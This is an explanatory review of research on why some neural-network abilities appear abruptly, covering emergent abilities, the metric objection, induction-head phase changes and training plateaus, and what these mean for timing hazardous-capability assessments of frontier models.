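# Theories that predict sudden skill acquisition in neural networks, and what they imply for hazardous capabilities

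## What counts as a sudden gain in ability?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts using data. As developers have built larger networks and trained them for longer, average error has tended to fall smoothly, but performance on some tasks has stayed near chance and then risen quickly. Several theories try to explain this difference. The quanta model treats knowledge as a collection of indivisible pieces that a network learns one at a time. Theories of skill composition derive thresholds from how complex tasks combine simple ones. Loss-threshold accounts hold that an ability appears once average error falls to a certain level. Studies of induction heads (components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it) trace one abrupt change to a mechanism inside the network.

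The theories also matter in practice because AI developers and government institutes assess frontier models, the most capable ones, for hazardous capabilities at intervals. Hazardous capabilities are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as autonomous cyberattack or help in making biological weapons. The assessments give little protection if such an ability can go from absent to reliable between them. Whether that can happen depends on what "sudden" means, and the literature uses the word in several senses.

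### Loss, scale and the stages of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the loss, which is the model's average prediction error. This error is usually measured by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Because the loss is averaged over all the tokens in the text, a skill that matters for only a few of them barely changes it.

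Scale means the parameters, data and compute used in training, with compute counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A scaling law describes how loss falls as a power law in scale. In its simplest form, the loss is L(N) = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. If α were −0.1, each tenfold increase in parameters would reduce the loss to 79% of its previous value. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

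The discussion so far concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the results, and training makes highly rated behaviour more probable. The scores can come from a second network fitted to human preferences or from an automatic check. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys "large reasoning models", which combine reinforcement learning with a search for answers at the time of use. A scaling law for pretraining loss does not cover reinforcement learning, which optimises reward instead. Reinforcement learning can also produce large gains without increasing a model's size. Wei and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that, after training on human feedback, beat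 much larger models in human ratings.

### Three axes

A performance curve can be steep with one quantity on the horizontal axis and flat with another.

One option is to track ability over training time within a single run, by comparing snapshots of the same network at successive steps. Induction heads form in a phase change, a short stretch of training in which the network's behaviour and internal mechanism both change markedly.

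Another is the amount of data, or the share of it that is relevant to the task. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small language model (Qwen2.5, half a billion parameters), reset the last layers of each to random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some scored near zero and the others scored 25% or more, 25% being the rate for guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing rate or better.

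Scale across models is the axis that matters most for assessments. Each point on it is a separate network with its own training run. A skill can appear suddenly during the training of every large model without any jump across scale, because two finished models of different sizes may both have it. We also cannot infer from a sharp difference between a small and a large model whether the large one learned the skill in an hour or over its whole run.

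Real model families usually don't vary parameters, compute and training data independently. Most of the families in Wei and colleagues' survey increased parameters and compute roughly in proportion, and many used the same number of training examples at every size, so the survey could not separate the effects of these quantities. They can be varied separately, however. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used a similar compute budget.

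### Four shapes

We can compare the steepness of different gains by their transition width, which is the factor by which training steps or compute must grow for performance to go from 10% to 90% of its final gain. A width of 2 means that most of the gain happens within one doubling of steps or compute.

A true discontinuity has a width of 1. The best candidates come from limits on what an architecture can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Because layers come in whole numbers, adding a single layer can make the problem solvable, though it doesn't guarantee that the network will solve it. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues on adding numbers longer than those in training,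 one-layer networks failed however wide the layer was. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks were deep enough, and the share of runs that succeeded then grew gradually with further depth.

Some theories predict a transition that is sharp only in an infinite limit. For example, the function x^n/(1 + x^n) is continuous for every finite n and becomes a step only as n goes to infinity. To take the function from 10% to 90% of its maximum, x must grow by a factor of 81^(1/n), which is 81 for n = 1, about 1.6 for n = 10 and about 1.04 for n = 100. Physicists treat boiling and magnetisation in a similar way, with the number of particles in the role of n. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that talk of phase transitions in networks stays qualitative unless the theorist specifies both the limit and the quantity that changes. A threshold theorem about the infinite limit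 therefore does not establish how wide the transition is in a network of realistic size.

A rise can also be steep but continuous at every size, with no limit involved. Finer measurements would then reveal the intermediate levels.

The remaining shape is a kink, where performance stays flat up to some point and then starts to climb, perhaps slowly. The slope changes abruptly, without a jump in performance. A forecast extrapolated from the flat part will fail, but assessors who test often enough after the kink have time to react. Caballero and colleagues have proposed scaling laws made of several power laws joined at such breaks in slope, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar tipping point when performance is plotted against pretraining loss.

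### Emergent abilities and the BIG-bench measures

Most later work uses the definition from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They added that the ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that performance stays near random up to a threshold of scale and then rises well above random. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2·10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters). The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at about 10^23 FLOPs (68 billion parameters).

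The fivefold difference between the two families suggests that arithmetic has no fixed threshold. Wei and colleagues agree, listing 14 tasks on which PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. They suggest better data as one possible reason.

Their definition also doesn't limit how wide the rise can be. For three-digit addition, Berti and colleagues report accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If 80% is the final level, the whole transition happens between the last two models, which differ in size by a factor of about 13. The rise could span that entire range or only a factor of 1.5 within it, and three data points are too few to tell which.

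BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, introduced two measures of how scores change with model size. Both start with the difference between the best and worst scores in a family of models ordered by size, counted as negative if the worst score comes after the best. Breakthroughness divides this difference by the square root of the median squared step from one model to the next, and linearity divides it by the square root of the mean squared step. One huge step among many small ones raises the mean much more than the median, so a single jump in score raises breakthroughness and lowers linearity.

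Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 and breakthroughness is 85/10 = 8.5. Linearity for the same scores is about 2.1. If the models had climbed from 5% to 90% in three equal steps, both measures would equal 3. Both formulas use the order of the model sizes but ignore how far apart the sizes are. High breakthroughness may therefore reflect a leap in ability or just a large gap in size between the models the developer trained.

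### The objection from the choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps come from how researchers score answers. They reasoned that if a model gets each of a task's k parts right independently with probability p, it gets the whole task right with probability p^k. On an exact-match test of a five-digit answer, the model's expected score is therefore p^5, because four correct digits earn no credit.

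Suppose p rises smoothly with compute, C, as p = C/(1 + C), where one unit of compute is the amount at which the model gets a single part right half the time.

| Compute | One part correct (p) | All five correct (p^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 67% | 13% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% |
| 8 | 89% | 55% |
| 16 | 94% | 74% |
| 32 | 97% | 86% |
| 64 | 98% | 93% |

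As compute increases from a quarter of a unit to one unit, the model's skill at each part more than doubles, but a 100-question test of the full task would barely show the improvement. Two more doublings of compute raise its success rate on the full task to 33%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden gains come from how ability is measured, using arithmetic with GPT-3 models. The abrupt curves became smooth when they counted wrong digits instead of requiring an exact match. Even with exact match, a larger test set showed that the small models scored above chance. In BIG-bench, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also produced artificial leaps in image models, which nobody had thought emergent, by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

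The evidence is weaker on how narrow the rises are. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. Berti and colleagues object that the curves with the larger test sets look smooth partly because the vertical axis is logarithmic, and that accuracy still goes from below 10% to nearly 100% at the last step. They also doubt that counting wrong digits is a good measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 where 9724 is correct has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. A few tasks, including one on the periodic table, showed jumps even when scored with partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to have proved that emergence never happens, and they concede that the independence assumption is false.

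The product rule delays success more than it steepens the rise. If loss per token follows (N/c)^α, as in their formula, the chance of k correct tokens is exp(−k(N/c)^α). Raising k moves this curve to the right by a factor of k^(1/|α|) but leaves its width unchanged, at about 22^(1/|α|). For α = −0.5, a five-token answer needs a model 25 times as large as a one-token answer does to reach the same success rate, and both transitions are nearly 500-fold wide. In the table, where p follows a different curve, the width shrinks from 81 for one part to 27 for five.

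The objection does not make the steep part unreal either. An intruder who can carry out four of the five steps of a network attack has not broken in, so for tasks that need every step to work, the all-or-nothing score measures what people care about. Partial credit is still useful for early warning, though Wei and colleagues found that loss on six emergent tasks improved while accuracy was still flat, and they could not use this to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise.

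### When a steep rise is a jump

For assessment purposes, a gain in ability is sudden if performance rises from near chance to reliable over a range of scale narrower than the gap between two successive assessments. Whether a gain counts as sudden therefore depends on the testing schedule as well as the ability.

The five-part task in the table has a transition width of 27. Assessors who test at 1 unit of compute and next at 64 units see a jump from 3% to 93%. On the same curve, testing at every doubling gives 3, 13, 33, 55, 74, 86 and 93%, with no step larger than 23 points. If a developer's training compute quadrupled every year, the rise from 10% to 90% would take almost two and a half years.

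Assessments can miss the rise if the gap between them is wider than the transition, but this is far from certain. If assessments are 64-fold apart and fall at random relative to the curve, one of them would land inside the 27-fold transition about four times in five. A transition that is narrower relative to the gap is easier to miss. The same schedule would miss a twofold transition five times in six.

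Chance in training adds to the uncertainty. Otherwise identical training runs can differ in their seed, which sets the random starting weights and data order. Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds per model size on a counting task and found some seeds whose performance rose abruptly with size and others whose performance rose almost linearly. On the addition task, runs fell into a successful cluster and a failing one, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss. Repeating a frontier training run hundreds of times would cost far too much, so assessors see only one run at each size. If the runs at two successive sizes fall into different clusters, performance will appear to jump even if the probability of success has barely changed.

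## What happens when a transformer forms induction heads?

The formation of induction heads was, as far as their discoverers knew, the first abrupt change in a neural network that anyone had traced to an internal mechanism. Induction heads give the network the modest skill of continuing a text the way it went the last time the current word appeared.

### The circuit

A transformer processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers at each token's position, and each layer can read and add to these numbers. An attention head compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each earlier position, then copies information from the positions whose keys match best.

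Take the sequence "Mr Tan thanked Mr", with each word as one token. The circuit needs two heads in different layers.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The record at "Tan" now amounts to "Tan, preceded by Mr", and the record at "thanked" to "thanked, preceded by Tan".
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Mr" forms a query for positions whose preceding token was "Mr". The position of "Tan" matches.
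3. The induction head copies "Tan" from that position, which raises the probability that the model gives to "Tan" as the next token.

A standard transformer with one layer can't do this, because the key at the second position would contain only "Tan", not the "Mr" before it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including names that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads on random sequences repeated twice, where knowledge of the language doesn't help.

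### The phase change in 34 models

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. These included small models with one to six layers and a "full-scale" series with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers defined in-context learning broadly as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

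In every model with more than one layer, the score rose early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A score of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the beginning. The rise took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the large models, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training, and between about 1 and 3 billion in the small models. More than 75% of the final in-context learning appeared in this window, and the score then stayed roughly constant.

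Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also showed a small bump, where it fell more steeply than before or after. Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the window. Afterward, the models were better at completing later appearances of "Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". We would expect both changes from a mechanism that copies whatever followed a token the last time it appeared.

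The change happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is one doubling of training, so the transition width is probably around 2. We can't estimate the width more precisely for the full-scale models because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each, spaced a factor of two apart. They saved the small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, and saw the same rapid change in much finer detail.

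### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

It is easier to show that induction heads form suddenly than to show that they produce most in-context learning, though the evidence for the second claim is strong in small models that contain only attention layers. Olsson and colleagues switched off individual heads in these models and found that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a related test. His team replaced the previous-token head's attention with an exact "look one token back" rule and recovered 99% of the added loss caused by removing the head.

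*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out, however, that switching off a head in a trained model shows only that the model needs the head at that moment. To show that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop, researchers must intervene in training.

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. In their "smeared key" models, each key blends the keys for the current and previous tokens in a learned proportion. This gives every head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

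The experiment also favours induction itself as the cause of improved in-context learning, at least in small models, over a rival explanation that the researchers raised themselves. In that explanation, the window is when a network learns to combine layers in general, and induction heads are only one of many mechanisms that become possible. But a one-layer network has no second attention layer to combine with the first, and it still gained in-context learning once induction was easy.

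The researchers had no head-removal results for the full-scale models, because the computation needed for a full set grows faster than model size. They rated their evidence for these models as medium and correlational. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the matching word in another language during translation, and another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task. These cases make a broad role for induction heads plausible, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning such heads provide.

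The score is also a crude measure of in-context learning in the usual sense of picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt have since attributed that ability mainly to a different set of heads. So the phase change may explain the 0.4 nats but not why few-shot performance on particular tasks improves in larger models.

### Why the parts arrive together

Neither half of the circuit reduces the loss much on its own. A record of the previous token is little use for induction until a later head searches it, and the search fails without the record. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) tested whether this dependence produces the abrupt change.

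Researchers trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on sequences containing two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The network had to output the third character's label. The researchers reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so memorising them was useless. Accuracy first plateaued at 50%, when the networks had learned to output one of the two labels in the sequence but not to pick the correct one. It then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

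Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out which parts of the circuit were delaying the others. They fixed the output of one part at its correct value from the first step of training and let the network learn the rest.

| What the researchers fixed | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
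| All of the previous-token operation | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop of about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The previous-token operation and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token operation and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| The previous-token operation and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The abrupt change therefore seems to come from three parts (recording the previous token, matching and copying) that would each develop smoothly if the others were already in place. Earlier work focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

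Singh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model in which training must find three vectors whose product matches a target. A simpler version uses three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should equal 1. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², and training changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc), with corresponding rates for b and c. If all three start at 0.01, then bc is only 0.0001, so a barely changes at first. The product takes about 98 units of time to reach 10% of its target, but only 2 more to reach 90%.

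If b and c are instead fixed at 1 and a starts at 0.01 again, the product reaches 10% almost at once and 90% about 2.2 units later. The climb takes about as long as before, but the long delay before it is gone. The transition width is about 1.02 with the delay and 24 without it, so a long delay can make an ordinary rate of learning look sudden.

### A simpler skill that leads the way

Interacting parts explain a delay, but not how a network starts learning when every part depends on others that don't exist yet. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, argues that the network first learns an easier strategy. His two-layer network was given eight labelled items, followed by an item to classify, with 32 possible labels. Accuracy rose slowly at first, as the network learned to pick at random among the eight labels it was given. This raises the success rate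 from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8 without any induction. Accuracy later jumped to near-perfect, just as both attention layers acquired their final patterns.

Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a model that has just two adjustable numbers, one for how strongly each token attends to its predecessor and one for how strongly the final item attends to a matching record. This reproduced the jump. To explain it, he wrote down an approximate loss with a third number, c, for how well the final classifier recognises the labels. If p is the strength of attention to the previous token and m is the strength of matching, the attention that the final item gives to the correct label is

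e^y / (e^y + 2N), where y = m · e^p / (e^p + N)

and N is the number of labelled items, here eight. One exponential sits inside another, and c multiplies the result. Suppose m is 9. If p is 0, each label gives its predecessor only 11% of its attention, and the final item gives the correct label 15%. If p is 5, those figures become 95% and 99.7%. Improving one layer therefore does little until the other is good, and then it does a great deal. Reddy describes this as a cliff in the loss.

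At the start, when all three numbers are zero, only c receives a training signal, which comes from the reward for ruling out labels that don't appear in the sequence. As c grows, m and p begin to receive a signal too, and the loss drops suddenly. If the sequence contains every possible label exactly once, there is nothing to rule out, and the formula implies that c receives no signal either. Reddy ran this version with six seeds. Two learned the induction solution, and the other four settled into a worse one.

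That result suggests that having enough layers doesn't guarantee that a network will learn induction. Unless the data offer an easier intermediate step, success depends partly on the random seed. Reddy notes that larger models may use other mechanisms, and that common training shortcuts may let them skip the slow phase. Natural text seems to provide enough help in practice, since every model with two or more layers that Olsson and colleagues studied formed induction heads.

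### What sets the timing

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, propose a more general account in which induction heads are one example of sparse attention. Attention is sparse when the correct prediction depends on only a few tokens in a long text. An untrained network spreads its attention evenly, so in a text of 512 tokens the relevant token gets about 0.2% of it. The network therefore learns to use that token very slowly, and until it does, training does little to increase its attention to the token. As the network gets better at using the token, it learns to attend to it faster, and the added attention in turn speeds up learning to use it.

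For a minimal network with this structure, they derived that the length of the initial plateau is proportional to T√d/B, up to a logarithmic factor, where T is the length of the sequence, d is the number of dimensions in each token's representation, and B is the number of times the relevant token appears. Doubling the sequence length therefore roughly doubles the plateau, while showing the relevant token four times instead of once cuts it to about a quarter. Simulations of the minimal network matched the formula almost exactly. Two-layer transformers showed the same tendencies, but with different exponents, which also depended on the training algorithm.

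Zucchet and colleagues then studied a task that requires an induction head, in which the network reads a list of pairs and must recall the partner of a given token. The plateau before the skill appeared grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. They suspect that the exponent is so high because two attention layers must learn sparse patterns together. Repeating the queried token within a sequence made the skill appear up to four times sooner, and using some tokens more often across the training set made it appear up to two times sooner. Too much repetition was counterproductive, because networks learned shortcuts such as answering with the most frequent partner.

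Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition a network needs in its training text to form induction heads. They generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurred in a passage and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the following token matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 20% of the time or less. The networks were identical, so this threshold is in the training data.

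For ordinary web text, a formula could predict the timing before training began. Induction heads started to form after about 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens, where B is now the number of passages the network processes per update and C is the length of each passage. Predicted and observed timings had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

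The constant may not carry over to other training set-ups. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained processed about a million tokens per update, in passages of 8,192 tokens. For these models, the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, well below the 1 to 3 billion that the researchers observed. Their learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

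The two studies seem to disagree about long texts. In the recall task, longer texts delay the skill, but in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments it appears after fewer updates when texts are longer. They attribute the difference to real text, where a longer passage makes the right token harder to find but also supplies more tokens per update and more repetitions. In the recall task, a longer text only makes the right token harder to find.

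A sudden change in the training data does not appear to cause the transition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found that these examples were spread evenly over the whole run. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples during the critical 100 steps. The parts seem to improve steadily until they are good enough to reinforce one another.

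If so, the earlier parts should help predict when the later ones will form. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), a preprint, used the development of the previous-token head to predict when induction would appear in six models from Pythia, a family of open models with published training snapshots. All six predictions were within 25% of the true time, with a median error of 5%. But five of the six models were variants trained on a deduplicated version of the data, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method would work for another model family or skill.

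### A jump in training time

There is good evidence of an abrupt change during training, and later work on larger models also finds that it happens early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three open models with about a billion active parameters and found that induction circuits had formed within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training. These figures are upper limits because the snapshots were far apart and one model's first snapshot came after 20 billion tokens. The circuit also kept changing after it formed. Only about a third of the heads that belonged to it either at formation or at the end of training belonged to it at both times.

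Fully trained models of different sizes show no jump in induction, except between one layer and two. The in-context learning score was nearly the same, about 0.4 nats, for a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The jump from one layer to two reflects an architectural limit like the one in the retrieval problem described earlier, and every modern language model has far more than two layers.

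Induction is also an unusually common skill. Text is so full of repeated names and phrases that learning it produces a visible bump in the average loss. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on the same curve. A rarer skill may also appear later in training, even if its parts interact in the same way.

If a transition happens late in training, some finished models could have the skill while others lack it, which is less likely with an early transition because most training runs would get past it. In the example with three numbers, a training run that stopped after 90 units of time would end with the product at 0.1% of its target, and one that continued to 110 units would end close to 100%. Two models could differ this much if the plateau for some skill were longer than the smaller model's training run but shorter than the larger one's. None of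 the induction experiments tests this possibility. Published jumps across scale don't show whether it happens either because, as Zucchet and colleagues point out, researchers usually plot them against total compute.

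## Why does training stall for a long time and then improve quickly?

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. At each step, the gradient measures how much a slight change to each parameter would change the loss, and parameters with larger effects move further. Parameters that currently have little effect on the loss barely move, so training stalls when a solution, like the induction circuit, needs several parts that are useless alone.

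A long stall followed by rapid improvement also appears in a network simple enough for its learning curve to have an exact formula, so the pattern does not require attention or language.

### Two weights multiplied together

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analysed deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. Stacking these layers doesn't let the network represent anything new, because the product of two tables is another table, but it does change how the network learns. Researchers still use these networks to study the effect of depth, as in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025).

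Under suitable starting conditions, a network learns the relationship between inputs and outputs as a set of components that don't interfere with one another. In a network with two layers of weights, each component depends on two numbers, u and v. Their product, s = uv, is how strongly the network has learned that component. The target strength, a, comes from the correlation between inputs and outputs in the data.

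The loss for this component is ½(a − uv)². Training changes u at the rate v(a − s) and v at the rate u(a − s), so each number grows in proportion to the other. The product s then changes at the rate (u² + v²)(a − s). If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, and u² and v² both equal s. This gives

ds/dt = 2s(a − s).

Growth is slow at the start because s is small, and slow at the end because a − s is small. The time needed to go from a starting strength s₀ to a strength s is

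t = (1/2a) · ln[s(a − s₀) / (s₀(a − s))].

If a is 1 and s starts at a/1000, s reaches 10% of its target after about 2.4 units of time and 90% after 4.6. The transition width, which is the ratio of the second time to the first, is 1.9. If s starts at a/1,000,000, those times are 5.8 and 8.0, and the width is 1.4. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units in both cases, but the wait before it is longer when s starts smaller.

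The number of layers has a larger effect. For a product of three equal weights, as in the earlier three-part circuit, the equation becomes ds/dt = 3s^(4/3)(a − s). The table gives the transition width for different numbers of weights.

| Weights multiplied together | Width from a start of a/1000 | Width from a start of a/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22 | 22 |
| Two | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Three | 1.25 | 1.02 |

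With a single weight, there is no plateau. With two weights, s grows exponentially at first, so even a tiny starting value causes only a moderate delay. For the width to be as small as 1.1, s would have to start at about 10^−20 of its target. With three, the percentage growth rate rises as s grows, so the wait is much longer relative to the climb. A transition that takes only a few per cent of a run is therefore easier to explain if at least three parts depend on one another.

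The learning time also depends on the target, a. Halving a doubles the time to reach any given fraction of it, so a network learns strong relationships in the data before weak ones. When Saxe and colleagues trained a network on 32 items with 1,000 features each, the components rose one after another in S-shaped curves close to those the formula predicted. A nonlinear network trained on the same items behaved similarly. Saxe and colleagues warn that this similarity probably depends on the task, and that the formula should stop being accurate once a network's nonlinear behaviour becomes important.

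The length of the plateau also depends on what the network has already learned. Saxe and colleagues trained a five-layer linear network to reproduce images of handwritten digits before training it to classify them. The network learned faster than one that started from small random weights, even counting the time spent learning to reproduce the images. Their analysis implies that this works only if the structure of the inputs matches the structure of the new task. A network that already has related skills may therefore quickly learn a skill that would take a long time to learn from scratch.

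### Sparse parity

In a linear network, the loss falls whenever s grows, even if the change is too small to notice. Sparse parity is harder because a partial solution does no better than guessing. The network receives a string of n random bits and must output whether the sum of k particular bits is odd or even, so it must learn which k bits matter. Suppose they are bits 3, 8 and 20. A network that uses only bits 3 and 8 is right half the time, because bit 20 is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged.

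A 50-bit string has 19,600 sets of three bits. In principle, 20 random examples are usually enough to identify the right set, since each wrong set agrees with a random example only half the time. The difficulty is the computation needed to find it.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, in which only two, three or four bits affected the correct answer. Simple feed-forward networks, and even networks with one specially designed neuron, solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs at the best learning rate. Transformers did too if they processed at least 16 examples per step. In most cases the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

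Learning time grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the length of the string and k is the number of relevant bits. If that power were exactly k, each extra relevant bit would multiply the training time for a 30-bit string by 30. The power increased for longer strings, so extrapolating from short ones would underestimate training time. Gradient descent on slightly noisy data can't avoid some growth of this kind with any network architecture.

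Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the idea that the network is searching at random for the right bits while its error curve is flat. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so some runs should have finished very early, but none of a million did. The starting weights largely determined how long a run took, while the order of the training examples mattered much less. If the search were random, a wider network should also learn faster, because it would make more attempts at once. In experiments with up to three million neurons, extra width eventually stopped reducing the typical learning time, though it made very slow runs rarer.

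One explanation is that the gradient contains a faint signal from the start. For a single neuron with equal starting weights, the average gradient is slightly larger on the relevant bits than on the others. With n input bits, k of them relevant, the difference is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), so each additional relevant bit shrinks it by a factor of √n. The number of examples needed to detect a signal through noise grows with the inverse square of the signal's size, so each additional relevant bit requires about n times as many examples.

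Training adds up this signal over many steps. Barak and colleagues tracked individual weights and found that those on the relevant bits grew steadily during the plateau. The error began to fall only once these weights were larger than all the others. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also grew during the plateau, and faster than in a network trained on random labels.

For a simplified network that multiplies k sums, each over its own block of n/k bits, the plateau provably fills almost the whole run when k is at least 3. The fraction of the run in which the error is below 49% is at most proportional to (n/k)^(1−k/2). With four relevant bits, doubling the string length halves this limit. The transition width therefore approaches 1 as strings get longer, but the change remains continuous at any finite length.

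The plateau depends on the network's architecture as well as the task, so the same skill can appear suddenly in one architecture and gradually in another. In wide networks whose neurons raised their input to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the beginning.

### Inside the plateau

Sparse parity has a single yes-or-no answer, so it is hard to tell what a stalled network has learned. Tasks with longer answers make this easier to see. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer with one layer and one attention head to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then add each neighbouring pair, keeping the remainder after division by 17. Every training step used new examples.

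The network soon learned to copy the first number but kept getting the sums wrong. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs matched the next one. Its internal representations of different positions had also become almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, had earlier found a similar partial solution in a network learning to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. That network copied its input before it suddenly learned to predict the missing entries.

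Between steps 50 and 150, the loss on the addition task barely fell, but the network's attention to the right numbers increased and its output became less repetitive. Gopalani and Hu then tested whether attention was causing the delay. Multiplying the attention to the right positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. When they gave the network its final attention pattern and trained only the later layers, the plateau disappeared.

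Giving the network the final version of its feed-forward layer instead did not remove the plateau. This doesn't fit the two-weight model, in which fixing either weight at its final value would remove the delay. One possible reason is that attention itself has several parts that depend on one another, since the network must learn queries and keys separately and then multiply them. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn.

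Repetition and near-identical representations also appear in language models at the very beginning of pretraining. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between representations at different positions started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. So the early signs of a plateau are not limited to toy networks, but these measurements don't show whether a large model goes through a similar stage before learning a particular skill much later.

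Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for specific parts of a solution during the plateau. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, finding the run of numbers with the largest sum, and several problems on graphs (networks of points and links). In six of the ten, the loss of the best model at each compute budget stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of compute, then dropped quickly. Since they measured loss directly, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the drop.

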